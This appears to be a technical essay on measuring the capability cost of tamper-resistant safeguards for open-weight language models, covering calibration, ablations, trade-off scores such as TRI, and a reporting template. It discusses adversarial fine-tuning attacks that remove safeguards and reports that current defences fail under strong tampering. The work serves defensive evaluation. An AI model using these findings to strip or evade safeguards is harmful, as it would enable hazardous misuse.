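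In the earlier example, a temperature of about 1.9 lowers model B's confidence from 90% to 65%, assuming the other three options share the remaining probability equally. Its ECE falls from 0.25 to 0, but B now matches model A, and its confidence still doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Changing the temperature can't restore lost discrimination because it leaves the order of the options the same and usually has little effect on which questions the model is surest about.

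Refitting helps some models more than others. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, reports that refitting cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.125 to 0.038 on average over 20 random splits of the data. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that refitting cut the ECE of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.144 to 0.062, but that of Gemma4-31B-Base only from 0.077 to 0.075.

These invented results show two kinds of damage.

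| Model | Accuracy | Signed gap | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after refitting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65% | +10 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Defence A | 64% | −20 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| Defence B | 64% | +11 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.58 |

Defence A has the worst ECE, but the developer can fix most of the problem by publishing the fitted temperature with the model. Defence B barely changed the ECE before refitting, but it caused the more serious loss because users can no longer tell which answers to check.

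The evaluator should also fit a separate temperature for each group of questions. If the best temperature is 0.6 for cell biology and 1.4 for law, no single temperature will be right for both. This would be a loss of capability even if each group appeared well calibrated after its own correction.

Averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier version may also repair calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) partly restored the calibration of instruction-tuned models by merging them with their base models. With a defended model, however, mixing in undefended weights could also remove the safeguard.

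### Allow for small samples and wide bins

ECE is rarely zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, because it counts chance gaps in both directions as errors. In a bin with n answers and a true accuracy of p, the average gap due to chance is about

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With ten equal bins and a typical accuracy of 70%, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.12 on 100 questions, 0.08 on 200 and 0.04 on 1,000. The smallest MMLU subjects are therefore nearly useless for measuring calibration. The ECE of 0.077 for Gemma4-31B-Base comes from only 200 test items, so much of it could be noise that temperature scaling would not remove.

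The evaluator can use a simulation to find the noise level for a test. For each question, the evaluator randomly marks the answer right with probability equal to the model's confidence, then computes ECE from these marks. The average over 1,000 repetitions is the ECE a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get. If the defended model's confidences are spread over more bins than the undefended model's, its noise level will be higher, and comparing the two raw ECEs would be unfair.

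The evaluator can compute a confidence interval for the difference between the models by repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and recomputing the difference each time. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* uses 2,000 resamples to get intervals for ECE, the Brier score and False Trust. Estimating the signed gap takes fewer questions than estimating ECE. With 1,000 questions, the signed gap's margin of error is about 3 points.

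Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 60% to 80%. Half of its answers have 62% confidence and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have 78% confidence and are right 62% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 16 points. Computing ECE with 5, 10 and 20 bins shows whether the result depends on bin width. The Brier score and log loss don't need bins, but they also get worse when accuracy falls, so a change in either doesn't prove that calibration has changed.

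### Repeat the test after benign fine-tuning

TAR's entropy term acts on the weights after a simulated attack, so the extra uncertainty may appear only once a user starts training the model. The evaluator can check for this without any new training by measuring confidence and accuracy on the checkpoints from the benign learning tests. Fine-tuning can also change an undefended model's confidence, so the evaluator has to compare the change in the defended and undefended models.

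Suppose that training on plant physiology moves the undefended model's signed gap on cell biology from +8 to +12 points, and the defended model's from −5 to −25. Relative to its accuracy, the defended model has become 20 points less confident and the undefended model 4 points more confident, so the defence accounts for a 24-point difference. A temperature fitted to the defended model as released would no longer be right after this training.

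The economics test by Tamirisa and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they report only accuracy. The near-chance scores on hazardous questions would look the same whether the models spread their probability evenly or were confidently wrong. Testing only the final checkpoint could also miss the effect, because the uncertainty might be temporary under benign training, as it was in their long attack on forget text, where entropy stayed near its maximum only early in the attack.

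## Attribute the loss and weigh it against the protection

A test can reveal a loss without showing its cause. Building a tamper-resistant safeguard involves training the model for longer, suppressing some knowledge or behaviour, and making that suppression hard to undo. Each of these could damage other abilities, and they call for different remedies. Better retain data may prevent damage from the longer training, but giving up tamper resistance won't restore an ability lost to the suppression itself.

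### Compare four models

An evaluator can separate the causes by adding a retain-only model to the three models from the fine-tuning test and giving all four the same tests:

- the undefended model
- the retain-only model, which starts from the undefended model and trains only on the retain set, for as many updates as the defended model
- the safeguard-only model, which has no tamper-resistance term but trains for the same number of updates
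- the defended model

Each model adds one thing to the model above it, so the drop in score between neighbours measures the loss from that addition. The scores below are invented.

| Model | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Ordinary cell biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65 | 74 | 70 |
| Retain-only | 63 | 70 | 69 |
| Safeguard-only | 61 | 68 | 52 |
| Defended | 56 | 40 | 45 |

The defended model lost 34 points in mathematics, 28 of them from tamper resistance. In cell biology it lost 25 points, 17 of them from the safeguard itself. Dropping tamper resistance to help biology students would recover only 7 points.

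These differences need error margins too. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of questions, the paired 95% margin is 0.7 points on MMLU and 2.4 points on GSM8K's 1,319 problems, so the safeguard's 2-point loss in mathematics could be chance. Each training run is also worth repeating with another seed.

To match TAR's number of updates, the safeguard-only model should go through Random Mapping and then 750 further updates on the retain loss alone. If it stopped after Random Mapping, the evaluator would attribute to tamper resistance any damage that 750 extra updates of any kind would cause. The two control models take much less compute to train than the defended one because they skip TAR's simulated attacks.

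Nobody seems to have published all four models for a tamper-resistant defence, but some comparisons cover part of the list. Plain fine-tuning on CTRL's data did as much damage as CTRL, and TAR lost far more on MMLU than unlearning methods without resistance. Che and colleagues compared RMU, a safeguard, with and without latent adversarial training, which was meant to strengthen it. With the addition, the MMLU score went from 59 to 60, MT-Bench from 6.8 to 7.1, and AGIEval, another set of exam questions, from 42 to 39. The addition did little damage, but it also added no resistance. After the strongest tampering attack, the model answered 64% of hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 57% for RMU alone. The comparison is loose because Che and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each method, so the two models may have trained for different lengths of time.

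In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) released a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models that includes three of the four needed here: one without safeguards, one with circuit breakers, and one with circuit breakers and latent adversarial training. They found that the two defended models performed about equally well overall and that the defenses had minor effects on general capabilities. An evaluator who trained the missing retain-only model could run the whole comparison.

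### Vary the strength of the defence

If tamper resistance causes a loss, more of it should usually cause a larger loss. A developer can check this by training several versions that differ only in the weight of the tamper-resistance term. For TAR, λ_TR could be 0 (the safeguard-only model), 1, 2, 4 and 8, with the number of updates fixed.

If the mathematics scores fall with each increase in the weight, as in 68, 65, 57, 40 and 22, the tamper-resistance term is very probably responsible. If the score is near 40 at every setting, including 0, something else is causing the loss. A sudden drop from 67 to 40 between two neighbouring settings might mean that training became unstable, and a slightly lower weight could avoid most of the loss. The developer should also measure resistance at each setting, because it may stop improving well before the capability loss stops growing.

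The 64 models that Che and colleagues released can be used for a version of this test at the safeguard stage. Each method's eight checkpoints are evenly spaced across training, so a later one usually has a stronger safeguard. But it has also trained for longer, so a loss that grows from checkpoint to checkpoint could come from either. A control model trained only on their retain data, at most 1,600 passages from Wikipedia, with checkpoints saved at the same steps, would separate the two. The evaluator could then plot each model's capability against its score on hazardous questions, which measures the safeguard's strength better than the checkpoint number does.

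The TAR model's retain data consisted of Wikipedia passages, which contain no conversations. This might help explain why the model could barely hold a conversation, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained with representation rerouting on the same retain data kept an MT-Bench score of 7.6.

Changing a defence's settings can also change the loss. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and TAR-V, a version of TAR from T-Vaccine's code, on three models each. In five of the six cases, the tuned defence lowered MMLU-Pro less than the default settings did. Booster's drop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 14 points to 8, and TAR-V's on Llama-3-8B from 13 to 7.

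The tuning ignored capability and selected for low harmfulness after a deliberately weakened attack. The smaller losses were a by-product, so a search that also rewarded capability might reduce them further. Five out of six is weak evidence, since six flips of a fair coin would give at least five heads 11% of the time. But two of the drops nearly halved, which is a good reason not to treat a loss at default settings as a fixed property of the method. Neither the default nor the tuned versions withstood the full-strength attack.

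### Compare the loss with the protection

A capability loss may be worth accepting if the defence provides real protection. Evaluations from 2026 found that current defences do not hold under strong tampering. Hossain and colleagues found this in language models, and *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for immunization methods, tested mostly on image models.

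A defence can still reduce what an attacker gains, so the size of the reduction matters. Che and colleagues report both this reduction and the capability loss for eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The goal is a low score on the hazardous questions.

| Method | Hazardous biology after the strongest tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| TAR | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |
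| RMU | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| PB&J | 64 | 63 | 7.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 65 | 59 | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| Gradient difference | 67 | 52 | 1.3 |
| ELM | 71 | 59 | 7.6 |

Some comparisons don't require deciding how much capability to give up for protection. Gradient difference reduced scores on both capability tests more than PB&J did and protected the model less, so PB&J is the better choice. Choosing between RMU and PB&J does require that decision, because RMU protects the model more but also reduces capability more.

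Che and colleagues rank the methods with a formula that subtracts the loss from the suppression:

score = (fall in hazardous accuracy − fall in utility) / (undefended hazardous accuracy − chance).

Utility is a weighted average in which MT-Bench counts for half, and MMLU and AGIEval for a quarter each. The formula uses hazardous accuracy before any tampering, so resistance to tampering doesn't raise the score. Representation rerouting scores highest at 0.96, followed by RMU at 0.84 and TAR at 0.09. With accuracy after the strongest tampering, RMU scores highest at 0.17, followed by representation rerouting at 0.09 and TAR at −0.07. No method then reaches a fifth of the ideal score.

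The evaluator should also ask where the protection comes from, because a less capable model writes less useful harmful answers. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT to grade replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model refuses and how specific and convincing its answer is. After tampering, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.76 on average and one with 8 billion scored 0.84. The small model refused about as often as the large one, so it scored lower mainly because it was less competent.

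CTRL and T-Vaccine may owe part of their apparent protection to the same effect. Even so, the badly damaged Llama models had an average harmfulness of at least 0.70 after malicious tampering. Refusals do seem to explain part of the released TAR model's protection. After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Reporting refusals and answer quality separately would let readers see which of the two a defence has changed.

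### What TamperTest's combined score can hide

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine protection and capability in a single number. They test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on hazardous biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on samples from MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC. Their tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is

TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt,

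taken over the whole attack. If we scale the attack to a length of 1, the integral is the average of the product over the attack.

Measuring throughout the attack shows how long the protection lasts. Suppose that during a 500-step attack, capability stays at 0.6 and safety drops suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3. If the drop comes at step 400, the TRI is 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.37. If it comes at step 50, the TRI is 0.20, though a test of the final model alone would give the same result in both cases.

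The product is high only when safety and capability are high at the same time. A model with perfect safety and no capability in the first half of the attack, then no safety and perfect capability in the second half, gets a TRI of 0. Multiplying its average safety by its average capability would give 0.25.

However, the product can give very different models the same score. A model with safety 0.9 and capability 0.5 scores 0.45, and so does a model with safety 0.5 and capability 0.9, even though the second gives an attacker half of the answers. Dahlgren and Muhamed add exponents to reflect different priorities, Safetyᵖ × Capabilityᑫ. With p = 2 and q = 1, the safer model scores 0.41 and the more capable one 0.23. Swapping the exponents swaps the scores, so the ranking depends on a value judgment that the evaluator has to make openly.

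The TRI also counts any failure to answer a hazardous question correctly as safety, whatever the cause. A model that guesses at every four-option question has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, for a TRI of 0.19. The TAR model scored lower than that, at 0.145 according to the results table or 0.161 according to the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average capability 0.144, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions and 14% of the others correctly. Lost knowledge alone would leave both figures near 25%, so the model must often have given answers that the grading program couldn't read, or favoured wrong options.

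Small differences in TRI mean little. The model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321 and the undefended baseline 0.316. With 100 hazardous questions and a capability of around 0.5, one more wrong answer at each measurement would produce that gap. The comparison also mixes model versions, because the baseline was Llama 3.1 and the defended models came from Llama 3.

Plotting safety against capability, with one point per model, avoids most of these problems. The evaluator can set a minimum capability in advance and compare protection only among the models that reach it.

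### Whether resistance has to cost capability

There is an argument that no defence can avoid a loss of capability. An attacker can change any weight in an open-weight model. If the safeguard relied on weights that nothing else needed, the attacker could change those and leave the rest of the model intact. A durable safeguard must therefore be entangled with general ability, so that removing the safeguard damages that ability too. On this argument, the entanglement means that installing the safeguard must also damage general ability.

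TAR fits this argument, since it resisted tampering best and had the worst MT-Bench score. But it is the only method in the table above that resisted strongly, so it can't establish a general rule. Gradient difference lost just as much fluency and gained almost no resistance, so a loss of fluency doesn't imply resistance.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the entanglement. The weights of an ordinary model already serve many abilities at once without making each of them worse. Entanglement implies a loss when somebody moves the weights away from their released values, but it doesn't determine how good the model is at those values. For example, the two-weight model from the section on fine-tuning learned hundreds of times more slowly after a change that left every output the same. That change also slowed learning on some benign tasks, so the loss may appear in fine-tuning instead of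 in the released model. I expect the argument to be more useful for deciding where to look for a loss than for proving that one exists.

The argument also depends on the model still having the capability the safeguard blocks. If the model never learned the hazardous knowledge, an attacker must teach it to the model from scratch rather than unlock it.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this by filtering the training data. They trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. The filter checked each document against a blocklist of suspicious terms, and a small classifier then reviewed the documents that contained at least two of them. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

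*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning, with no observed loss of unrelated capabilities. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences in its comparison resisted. Each row below is a separately trained model. The hazardous score averages two sets of questions, and the general score averages MMLU with tests of common sense, physical reasoning and word prediction.

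| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final phase | Hazardous score | MMLU | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 29.9 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist only | 31.0 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

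The general score suggests that filtering does not reduce capability and may even help, but almost all of the highest score's lead comes from a 7-point rise on the word-prediction test. That rise could be variation between training runs or an effect of the changed mix of text in the final phase.

MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strictest filter, leaving 91% of the above-chance accuracy. The two models with the strict filter in the final phase have the lowest MMLU scores, whichever filter was used in pretraining. This looks like a small dose-response effect, although each configuration was trained only once. Worse performance on biology may account for much of the fall in MMLU. The four biology-related subjects make up about 5% of the benchmark, so dropping from 50% accuracy to chance in all of them would lower the average by 1.3 points. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly score MMLU without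 these subjects and report high-school and college biology separately.

The strict filter is crude, which puts the models' knowledge of ordinary biology at risk. At a threshold of 50%, the classifier removed only 0.9% of the pretraining documents, so it rates about nine tenths of what the strict filter removes as more likely harmless than harmful. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much data may affect the models in ways that standard benchmarks don't capture. None of the general tests requires a long written answer, and the models had no instruction training.

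The filtered models can still use information in the prompt, so a student could make up for some of this loss by pasting in a textbook passage and asking about it. Adding circuit breakers impaired this ability for text related to biological weapons. An evaluator can check for the same impairment in harmless biology with an open-book test. If a defended model fails even when the prompt contains the answer, it has lost some of its ability to use the text it is given, as well as factual knowledge.

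In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that filtering may contribute little or nothing to the reported resistance. If they are right, filtering still shows that a developer can withhold knowledge with little measured loss of capability, but it no longer shows that resistance can be achieved with little loss. That would remove the best counterexample to the entanglement argument without proving the argument.

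### A minimum set of tests

Few evaluators have the resources to run every test, so it makes sense to start with those that reveal the most for the least compute. The figures below are rough estimates of the compute each test takes for one model, measured in runs of MMLU. They assume 150 tokens per MMLU question, 400 per written answer, and fine-tuning runs of 1,000 steps with 8,000 tokens each. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it without training.

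| Order | Test | Loss it can reveal | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 school mathematics problems with written solutions | Broken or incoherent writing | 0.04 |
| 2 | 200 harmless open questions near the suppressed subject, with each reply sorted by type of failure | Lost near-domain knowledge, needless refusals | 0.04 |
| 3 | All of MMLU, with the option probabilities saved | Losses by subject, flipped answers, poor calibration | 1 |
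| 4 | 3,000 questions on common and rare facts, some of them translated | Losses in the long tail and in other languages | 0.3 |
| 5 | Tests 1 to 3 on the retain-only and safeguard-only models | The cause of the losses | About 20, mostly for training |
| 6 | Fine-tuning on one near-domain task, in 21 runs across three models | Slower or limited learning | About 240 for all three |

The mathematics problems come first because they would have exposed the TAR models' worst known failure at a small fraction of the cost of MMLU. With 200 problems, the margin of error is about 6 points, which is too wide to detect small losses but narrow enough to detect a collapse. If the model collapses, the developer should repair it before paying for the remaining tests.

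The rare-fact test takes little compute, but it comes after MMLU because somebody has to write and check the questions, and the loss it is meant to detect is still only a prediction. The controls in test 5 usually require the developer's help, since outsiders seldom have the training code and data. The fine-tuning test comes last only because it is expensive. A developer who advertises a model as a base for fine-tuning should run that test regardless of the other results, following the protocol described earlier.

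### A reporting template

In their study of immunization, Li and colleagues require a defended model to keep its original performance, resist harmful adaptation, and remain adaptable to benign tasks. A report should cover all three for the same released checkpoint, because a developer could otherwise show the capability of one version and the protection of another. The entries below are invented, and some continue the four-model example.

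| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Defended version 2, compared with the undefended model it came from |
| Test conditions | Same prompts and grader; unreadable answers 6% defended, 0% undefended |
| Headline benchmark | MMLU 65 → 56; 78% of above-chance accuracy kept; 2,042 answers went from right to wrong and 775 from wrong to right |
| Written answers | GSM8K 74 → 40 |
| Near-domain knowledge | Cell biology 70 → 45; 44% of above-chance accuracy kept |
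| Calibration | Average confidence minus accuracy in cell biology: +8 → −15 points |
| Fine-tunability | Steps to the threshold 200 → 600, each model at its own best learning rate; best score 60 → 58 |
| Protection | Hazardous questions: 70 undefended; 28 defended, 30 after the benign fine-tuning above, 52 after the strongest tampering tested |
| Cause of the loss in mathematics | Extra training 4 points, safeguard 2, tamper resistance 28 |
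| Acceptable loss, set before testing | 5 points on MMLU, 10 on GSM8K; exceeded on both |
| Not tested | Rare facts, other languages, tool use |
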